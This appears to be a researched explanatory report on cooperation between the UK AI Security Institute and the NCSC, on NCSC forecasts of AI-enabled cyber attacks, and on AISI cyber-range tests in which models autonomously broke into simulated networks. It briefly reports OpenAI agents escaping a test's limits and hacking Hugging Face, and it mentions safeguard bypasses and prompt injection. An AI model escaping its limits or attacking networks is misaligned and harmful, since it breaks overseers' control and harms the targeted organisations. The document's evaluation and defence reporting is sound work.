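# How the UK AI Security Institute's cyber team works with the National Cyber Security Centre

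## What AISI and the NCSC each do, and how they are connected

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models. Its cyber researchers measure how much those models can help someone break into computer systems or defend them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber agency. It assesses cyber threats to the country and advises organisations, such as hospitals and water companies, on how to protect themselves. The two bodies' work overlaps where attackers or defenders use AI. AISI can test what a model is able to do under controlled conditions, and the NCSC has intelligence on what attackers are doing.

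### Testing models and tracking attackers

AISI works on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of its cyber tests are single tasks, such as finding a vulnerability (a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use). Others run on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model can safely attempt an attack from start to finish.

AISI also tests safeguards, the measures that make a deployed model refuse or block harmful requests. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release of December 2025, includes results from both kinds of testing. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules grew from minutes to several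 hours between one model generation and the next, though they could still bypass every system they tested.

Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The AI Security Institute reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the pattern holds, defenders have roughly half a year after a cyber capability first appears in a closed model before it appears in an open one, which no company controls.

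These results do not measure the threat to the UK. When the government published the 2025 figures, it said they were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. A success rate on test tasks does not show how many criminals use such models, which targets they choose or whether ordinary defences would stop them. The NCSC is responsible for those questions. Ministers call it the national technical authority for cyber security, a role that includes the security of AI. It issues guidance to everyone from households to large organisations, takes reports of incidents, helps victims respond, and publishes formal judgements about how the threat is likely to change.

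On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham used evidence from both bodies in a single answer to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he first quoted a letter from AISI, whose directors believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The answer paired AISI's technical judgement about where models are going with the NCSC's count of reported attacks. The count is limited because it depends on victims recognising that an attacker used AI and choosing to report it, and Burnham did not give the underlying numbers.

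### Access by agreement

AISI can download open-weight models, as anyone can, but it relies on companies for access to their closed models. This arrangement goes back to AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which wrote in its first progress report that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving it "deep model access". The Taskforce did not describe the terms. AISI now advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, and it tests systems before and after their release. In return for access, it tells companies about the weaknesses it finds so that they can strengthen their safeguards.

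The arrangement was still voluntary in late 2026. That July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from AI companies were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but he did not announce a power to compel them.

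AISI's knowledge of the most advanced closed models therefore depends on the cooperation of the firms it is checking. No law requires developers to give AISI access, so they could delay or limit it. The NCSC's evidence comes from intelligence and from organisations that have been attacked, so an AI company could not cut off either source by refusing to cooperate.

### From taskforce to security institute

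AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in April 2023 with £100 million of funding (UKTN, *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*, 2023). Technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth chaired it, and in September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its stated purpose was to have a neutral third party develop tests of advanced models, so that AI companies were not "marking their own homework". The first risk it described was that a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase cyber security threats.

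Three of the seven initial members of the Taskforce's advisory board were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. Keast-Butler's seat is the earliest documented link between AISI and GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, but it is not evidence that technical staff were working together. For its research on AI and cyber security, the Taskforce announced a "deep collaboration" with Trail of Bits, a private security firm. The Taskforce's progress report did not mention the NCSC.

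The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), later in 2023. In a review of its first year, the institute listed Keast-Butler and Collins among its advisers and reported a technical team of over 30 researchers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had employed one researcher with frontier AI experience when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. AISI now has over 100 technical staff.

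Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He presented this as a change of emphasis and said the institute's work would stay the same. The accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said AISI would concentrate on risks with security implications, including cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community".

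Kyle repeated the plan ten days later in a written statement to both Houses of Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and with the wider national security community, "building on the expertise" of the NCSC. It would test models from any country, open or closed, and share its research with allies. Kyle did not explain how AISI would build on the NCSC's expertise, but his wording suggests that ministers saw the NCSC as the senior authority on cyber security and AISI as the specialist in what models can do.

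### AISI's place in government

AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. Its own website places it elsewhere because of a reorganisation in the summer of 2026.

The Taskforce and then AISI were part of DSIT from 2023. DSIT also ran national cyber policy, and in June 2025 it took over responsibility for the cyber security of government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). For about a year, DSIT was responsible for AISI, national cyber policy and the protection of the government's own systems.

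Burnham broke up DSIT when he took office in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed AISI more specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No. 10, core Cabinet Office functions and an AI Taskforce. The taskforce is a separate unit for AI strategy, though it shares a name with AISI's predecessor. Consistent with the move, the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September, and the same appointment made Leung security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

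At the end of November, AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT, which the Prime Minister had dissolved four months earlier. This was in the footer of the page on which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

Cyber policy went to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), together with the Government Digital Service. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) described this as the first separation of AI security work from the cyber brief. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter, government affairs counsel at the software company Elastic, worried about whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated across departments, and what a failure would mean for AISI and the NCSC, which in her view depend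 on close collaboration. She also saw an advantage in AISI's new position, which gives it more direct influence over decisions that cut across government.

Carter's concern is reasonable, but it applies more to policy than to AISI's link with the NCSC. The NCSC stayed inside GCHQ throughout, so the two bodies had never shared a department. The reorganisation moved AISI away from the officials who write cyber law and closer to the Prime Minister, whom its directors briefed by letter in November.

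### The documented channels

The most direct official description of the relationship is one line in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published that December. It names the NCSC and defence science agencies as experts who "work closely with AISI to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience". The factsheet also says that AISI's test findings inform its day-to-day engagement with national security partners, AI companies and foreign counterparts. This is good evidence that results reach the security agencies routinely, and not only when AISI publishes a report, but the government did not explain who sends what to whom, or how often.

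In its review of 2025, AISI reported that it had held several briefings and crisis exercises that year, some with security bodies and some with other parts of government. They were meant to prepare officials for new AI capabilities and speed up their joint response in an emergency. The NCSC probably took part, given its role in cyber incidents, but AISI refers only to "national security partners".

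A third channel is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership between government, universities and industry. Pat McFadden, then the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, announced it at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference on 25 November 2024. Its initial funding was £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). LASR covers threats to AI systems as well as threats from them, so its scope is wider than that of AISI's cyber testing.

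Published lists of LASR's members differ. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) includes the NCSC and the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name at the time) among the launch partners, along with GCHQ, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* includes the NCSC, GCHQ and DSIT but has no separate entry for AISI. AISI was part of DSIT, so the omission may not mean it wasn't a partner. LASR's website, *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, has a single entry for "HM Government".

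There is therefore good evidence that AISI was a member of LASR at its launch, and the February 2025 announcements repeated that AISI would work with the laboratory. It is harder to establish what AISI has contributed. When Plexal, the innovation company that runs LASR's work with industry, announced a later collaboration with the technology firm Cisco, it named GCHQ and the NCSC as the government participants. LASR seems to be something both AISI and the NCSC take part in, rather than the main way they work together.

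Joint publications are stronger evidence because they attach both names to a particular piece of work. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* page lists a joint post with the NCSC on how defenders can use frontier AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was issued jointly by AISI, the NCSC, the Cabinet Office and DCMS on 12 October 2026. It describes the most specific shared task on record, which is to work out how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. The government is concerned that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies its existing plans assume. The task needs expertise from both bodies, since AISI studies how agents behave and the NCSC supports organisations under attack.

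The NCSC also has its own AI research programme. In October 2026 it introduced a new AI chapter in its "research problem book", its published research agenda. The introduction opens by citing the NCSC's own publications and a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those opening lines do not mention AISI, but that alone is weak evidence about whether AISI is involved in the research.

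### What is not public

AISI and the NCSC do not appear to have published a formal agreement with each other, although AISI has announced a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. An agreement with the NCSC may exist and be classified, or the two may work together without one, as parts of the same government often do. There are also no public figures for how many people work on the relationship, or for any exchange of staff.

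AISI and the NCSC probably exchange classified information. The NCSC's assessments draw on secret intelligence, and AISI tests some models before the public knows their capabilities, so each holds information that would be useful to the other. The 2025 factsheet suggests that AISI regularly shares its findings with national security partners. The only public evidence of sharing in the other direction is the ministers' phrase about building on the NCSC's expertise, which doesn't establish whether AISI's researchers see intelligence on real attackers when they decide what to test.

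## The NCSC's public forecasts of AI's effect on cyber attacks

The NCSC published assessments of how AI would change cyber attacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. In the first, its analysts mainly expected better phishing emails. By the end of 2026 they thought it highly likely that by 2028 there would be an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure, the systems the country depends on for things like energy, water and health care. They expected throughout that AI would mostly strengthen methods attackers already use.

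### How the NCSC makes an assessment

NCSC Assessment is the name of both the centre's analytical arm and its formal judgements. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and ask partners in government, industry and other countries for expert input. They then write "key judgements", short statements about what is happening or will happen. They work to the standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who oversees the methods of intelligence analysts across government.

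The public assessments may start out classified. On the day the 2025 assessment came out, McFadden (2025), in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, told a conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". The 2024 and 2025 texts give little of the evidence for their judgements. They have no list of references and do not credit any judgement to a particular source.

Analysts attach a phrase from the probability yardstick to their predictions. The yardstick ties ordinary words to ranges of likelihood:

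| Term | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

On the yardstick, a "realistic possibility" means a 40 to 50 per cent chance, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. In May 2025, the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged behind or did not change. That estimate applies only if defenders fail to keep up, and there would still be some risk if they did keep up. The NCSC gave no probability for the condition, so readers cannot work out the overall risk.

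The terms also say nothing about severity. A highly likely event may do little damage, and a remote one may be a disaster.

### January 2024: better phishing, less help with malware

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an NCSC report dated 24 January 2024, covered the following two years. Its main judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, but unevenly. Attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree.

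A table in the assessment set out the unevenness. It divided attackers into three classes:

- highly capable states
- other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups
- less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (hackers with a political cause)

For each class, the analysts estimated how much AI would help with five activities: researching a target, social engineering, making malware and exploits, moving through a network after breaking in, and stealing data. Their ratings, from lowest to highest, were "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

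Social engineering means tricking people into giving an attacker access, often with a phishing email. The analysts expected AI to give "uplift" in social engineering to highly capable states and to the middle tier of attackers, and "significant uplift", from a low base, to the least skilled. Generative AI could already write convincing messages without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often reveal phishing. That presumably matters most to attackers who could not write such messages themselves.

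For malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), the entries were "realistic possibility of uplift" for highly capable states, "minimal uplift" for the middle group and "moderate uplift" from a low base for the least skilled. The entry for states is a probability while the others are sizes, apparently because of training data. The NCSC thought AI could generate malware that evades current security filters, but only if it was trained on good exploit data. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had collected enough malware to train AI for this purpose.

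The entry for the least skilled attackers is harder to reconcile with the rest of the assessment. Elsewhere the analysts wrote that any limited help with malware was highly likely to benefit only attackers who were already capable. They did not explain the difference, but they expected organised criminals and others in the middle skill group to pass AI-enabled tools on to novices, so perhaps a novice would gain by buying a tool that someone else had built.

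The NCSC based its ransomware judgement on its judgement about phishing. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. To use it, criminals need a way into the victim's network, and phishing often provides one. Since AI makes phishing easier, the NCSC judged that AI would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat over the following two years. The NCSC put the chance of a contribution at 55 to 75 per cent and did not estimate how large the contribution would be.

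In all of this, the NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning advanced AI that transforms society, such as a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. It said the assumption needed to stay under review, because a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malware and find ways to exploit zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no fix yet.

The assumption mattered because the analysts expected a shortage of data, expertise and money to limit advanced uses of AI to a few groups. They saw a realistic possibility that these barriers would weaken as better models spread. A general-purpose model that can already find vulnerabilities weakens the barriers considerably, because an attacker no longer has to collect data and train a specialised system.

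### May 2025: software flaws become the main concern

In 2024, the NCSC said that AI would primarily help attackers with social engineering. Sixteen months later, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps attackers find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

The NCSC was most confident in its forecasts about vulnerabilities that are already public. When a software company discloses a flaw and issues a fix, attackers work out how to exploit the flaw and search for systems where the fix has not been installed. The time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It thought this was highly likely to add to the threat to critical national infrastructure and its suppliers. It was particularly worried about poorly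 secured operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches.

Defenders can use AI too, but the NCSC's analysts saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. They concluded that there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that were more exposed. A remote chance means at most 5 per cent, so the chance that someone goes without access is at least 95 per cent, which supports the forecast of a divide. The claim that a large proportion of systems would be more exposed is a separate judgement, for which the NCSC published no figures.

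For zero-days, the NCSC's analysts expected the main gains to go to skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own. In this context, they raised the "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable. They also expected skilled criminals to concentrate on getting around the safeguards of available models, so that they could sell AI-enabled tools to less skilled customers. AISI measures how well such safeguards resist these attempts.

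The NCSC considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and said skilled people would need to stay involved. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent. This forecast has since been challenged more than the NCSC's others, because models have improved quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports two 2026 models that substantially exceeded its earlier trends. RUSI, a defence and security think tank, notes that one of them, Anthropic's Mythos, carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in AISI's tests. These results make the NCSC's probability look low, but they do not prove the forecast wrong, because it was about advanced attacks by real attackers.

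The NCSC dropped its assumption that there would be no breakthrough and warned that "technical surprise is likely". It also covered the security of AI systems themselves, which it had left out in 2024. As organisations connect AI to their data and equipment, attackers can use the AI to reach them, for example through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. The NCSC was almost certain that the spread of AI through the UK's technology, particularly its critical infrastructure, gave attackers more targets.

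### 2026: attacks on essential services

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave the next public forecast in a lecture at RUSI on 17 June 2026. According to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, he said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in the legacy technology of critical national infrastructure. Legacy technology is ageing equipment and software that is often hard to update or replace. Horne said recent frontier models had proved effective at finding vulnerabilities. He also said the NCSC had dealt with more than 200 incidents in a year affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it, and believed about 75 per cent were linked to states.

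The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) also gives the term as "highly likely". The think tank's own summary, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), uses "likely" and adds that the exploitation would be "at scale". As a yardstick term, "likely" would mean a probability of 55–75 per cent rather than 80–90 per cent. Horne's own words are the better guide, and RUSI may have used "likely" in its everyday sense.

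Horne attributed the judgement to "our latest assessment". He may have meant an early or classified version of *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the period to 2028 that the NCSC published with its annual review in November.

The NCSC published the review on 3 November. Its most prominent judgement, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*, was that a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure involving AI-powered malware was highly likely by 2028. A single such attack would make this forecast correct, even if it caused little disruption. In the headline of its press release, the NCSC described the UK as "facing" such attacks "within two years", which leaves out the 10 to 20 per cent chance that none happens.

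The review also judged it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It described China as the state best placed to use AI against the UK's critical infrastructure and judged it highly likely that China intended to do so.

The NCSC still did not expect AI to change the nature of attacks. The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. According to Constantin, it was "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier, which implies that people would still direct the work and AI would let them do more of it.

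Horne made a similar point in the speech that accompanied the review. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes him warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because attackers could now find and exploit old vulnerabilities on a huge scale. "Real prospect" is not a yardstick term, so his warning cannot be converted into a probability.

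ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) describes two critical vulnerabilities, found the week before with the help of AI, in a programming language that 70 per cent of websites depend on. Breaking into a web server through a software flaw is a familiar method, even when the flaw is newly discovered. The NCSC can therefore be right that AI mostly scales up existing techniques while organisations still face a rush of urgent updates.

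The review's figures also support the idea that attackers had not needed new methods. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with an attacker exploiting an application open to the internet, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service.

They give less support to the 2024 forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks. In May 2025, McFadden said the NCSC had received almost 2,000 reports of attacks the previous year, of which 90 were significant. For the year to August 2026, Constantin gives 1,831 reports, with 80 rated nationally significant. But reports are an imperfect measure of volume, and the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents. Earlier in 2026, Horne spoke of four nationally significant incidents a week, or about 200 a year, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 80. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Burnham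 described to MPs came in November, after the period the review covers.

### What changed between the forecasts

| Subject | Earlier judgement | Later judgement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 2024: AI likely to contribute to the global threat | 2025: no specific judgement. 2026: AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure highly likely by 2028 | Hardened |
| Known vulnerabilities | 2024: AI highly likely to make it harder to install fixes in time. 2025: AI almost certain to help attackers exploit them | June 2026: use against legacy technology in critical infrastructure highly likely by 2028 | Hardened |
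| Use by states | 2024: already using AI, to varying degrees | 2026: routine use highly likely by 2028 | Hardened |
| Main benefit to attackers | 2024: social engineering | 2025: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Replaced |
| Attack methods | 2024: improved versions of existing ones | 2025 and 2026: the same | Stayed |
| Role of people | 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | 2026: AI almost certain to be a force multiplier | Broadly stayed |
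| AI breakthrough | 2024: assumed not to happen | 2025: technical surprise likely | Assumption dropped |

The NCSC's forecasts have become more serious mostly through changes in the events they describe, which a comparison of the probability terms alone would miss. In 2025, the NCSC judged it "almost certain" that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities in general. In June 2026, it judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit them in old technology in essential services. The 2026 forecast describes a more specific event, so it can be a more serious warning even with a lower probability.

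The end date of the forecasts also moved, from 2025 to 2027 and then 2028. Some of the change in the forecasts may therefore reflect the extra time in which an attack could happen, rather than a more pessimistic view of AI.

### Whether the forecasts drew on AISI's work

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 assessment names AISI. The omission in 2024 is unsurprising, because the institute was only a few months old and had little to contribute. A mention would have been natural by May 2025, when the institute had been testing models for more than a year and ministers had told Parliament that it would build on the NCSC's expertise.

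The absence of AISI's name is only weak evidence that the NCSC did not use AISI's results, because the NCSC would probably have published much the same words either way. The analysts acknowledged "expert input" from government, industry and international partners without naming individual contributors. AISI is part of government, so it could have been one of them. The 2025 text was also a declassified intelligence assessment, and analysts have good reason to leave out who told them what. If AISI had shared results from a model that was not yet public, crediting those results could have exposed a company's confidential information.

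The November 2026 assessment opens with the same description of its sources, which lists types of evidence rather than organisations. By then AISI had far more evidence to offer, including the Mythos results, which came too late for the 2025 forecast. Horne's remark in June about what frontier models had demonstrated shows that such test results were shaping the NCSC's public warnings. Those results could have come from AISI, the companies that built the models or the NCSC's own research.

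## AISI's simulated network attacks and the NCSC's response

On 1 December 2026, the NCSC published advice that openly relied on an AISI test. In that test, two OpenAI models working without human help had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI had built. At the start of the year, no publicly released model had finished a much easier range.

### The Last Ones

AISI's early 2026 study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, or ranges. One, called The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. The other represents an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, and a complete attack takes seven steps. The steps form a chain, so a model has to keep to a plan for a long time and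 recover when something fails.

AISI limited the computing used in each attempt by capping the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. The relationship was log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI found no point at which the gains stopped. The person running the model needs a larger budget to get this improvement but no technical skill.

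The best single attempt reached step 22. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours to get that far and 14 hours to complete the whole range, so more than half the work was in the last ten steps. It later raised the 14-hour estimate to about 20 hours, which makes comparisons with human time rough. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and none got past the third.

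These attempts were cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

AISI announced in April 2026 that a model had finished The Last Ones for the first time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

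AISI also tracks growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mythos and another 2026 model exceeded the earlier trend, so a doubling time calculated from older models would understate the recent pace. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some important ways. AISI had built a vulnerable route into the network, nobody was defending it, and a model was not penalised for setting off alerts. Completing the range showed that a model could find and follow a long route that was certain to exist, but not what it would do in a network whose designers had tried to leave no route.

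### Zero Energy

AISI built a series of harder ranges to answer that question and consulted the NCSC on them, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI worked with the US security company SpecterOps on Zero Energy, and that the NCSC helped to review the security architecture. The review makes it less likely that the models succeeded only because AISI had designed a weak network. It is also a documented case of the NCSC contributing to an AISI experiment before there were results.

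Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated security software. According to AISI's abstract for the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a route that nobody had intentionally planted.

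Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details or internet access. AISI instructed it to gain administrator control of the research section and gave it no other guidance. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
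| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as its predecessor and cost about 40 per cent as much. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November. The fastest run, cited in the headline, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range's network, so the comparison some coverage made between those five months and the five-hour run does not show how fast a human attacker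 would have been.

AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Its researchers were also struck that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if it can either find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of complete attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the Critical rating, particularly on the second condition.

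Irregular, an outside evaluator, had reached a more cautious conclusion about the earlier model. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two findings may be compatible, since Zero Energy followed many good security practices but was not fully hardened. It had a configuration mistake and lacked some protections.

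### Limits of the Zero Energy test

An error in the network's configuration affects the result most. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence that a model can take over a network from the inside than that it can break in from the internet. The next version of the range will test those two starting points separately.

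Zero Energy ran automated security software but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network. The median run took 15 hours, which would have given an attentive security team a long time to notice something. Irregular's tests are another reason to doubt that a model could avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but scored 52 per cent on tasks that involved evading detection, against Sol's 51 per cent.

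AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with those protections and updates would probably have been harder to attack.

The effect of the network's size and design is less clear. It was smaller than most company networks and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. A larger network takes longer to explore, but staff can be tricked and old equipment often has known flaws, so a real company might be harder or easier to break into. All 23 successes came from the same network, so they show that the models could beat it reliably but are weak evidence of what proportion of other networks they could beat.

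Finally, anyone using the public version of Astra would face the safeguards that AISI had disabled. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to those it considers risky.

AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that solves every run has not reached its limit, so Zero Energy cannot show how much harder a network the Astra models could handle. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, the use of AI that the NCSC's forecasts mostly describe.

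### The NCSC's response on 1 December

The NCSC published Peter Haigh's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day that AISI's results appeared. The response came so quickly that the NCSC must have known the results in advance, most likely from AISI.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the post called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC concluded that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK networks run by businesses and other large organisations. It was most concerned about organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, its more demanding standard for essential services.

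The NCSC did not say how large the proportion was. "Possible – perhaps likely" is also vaguer than the language of its formal assessments, because "possible" is not on the probability yardstick. This vagueness suits the evidence, because one simulated network gives no basis for estimating how many real networks are vulnerable.

The NCSC declined to conclude that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today, and said such attacks would probably be detectable. AISI had not tested detection, so the NCSC must have based that view on something else, perhaps its experience of real incidents. Detection would help only organisations that monitor their systems and can act on an alert in time.

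Most of the advice was about reducing what an attacker can reach from the internet:

- Organisations should disconnect any system that does not need to be online and put many of the others behind a login system or a private company network.
- They should install security updates on the systems that remain exposed "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor them continuously.
- They should plan to replace or remove any exposed old system that they cannot scan, update or monitor, and assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside it.

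The NCSC also recommended passkeys (a replacement for passwords that resists phishing), tested backups and practice at responding to incidents. It acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but the risk of putting it off had changed. The NCSC said that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now probably out of date.

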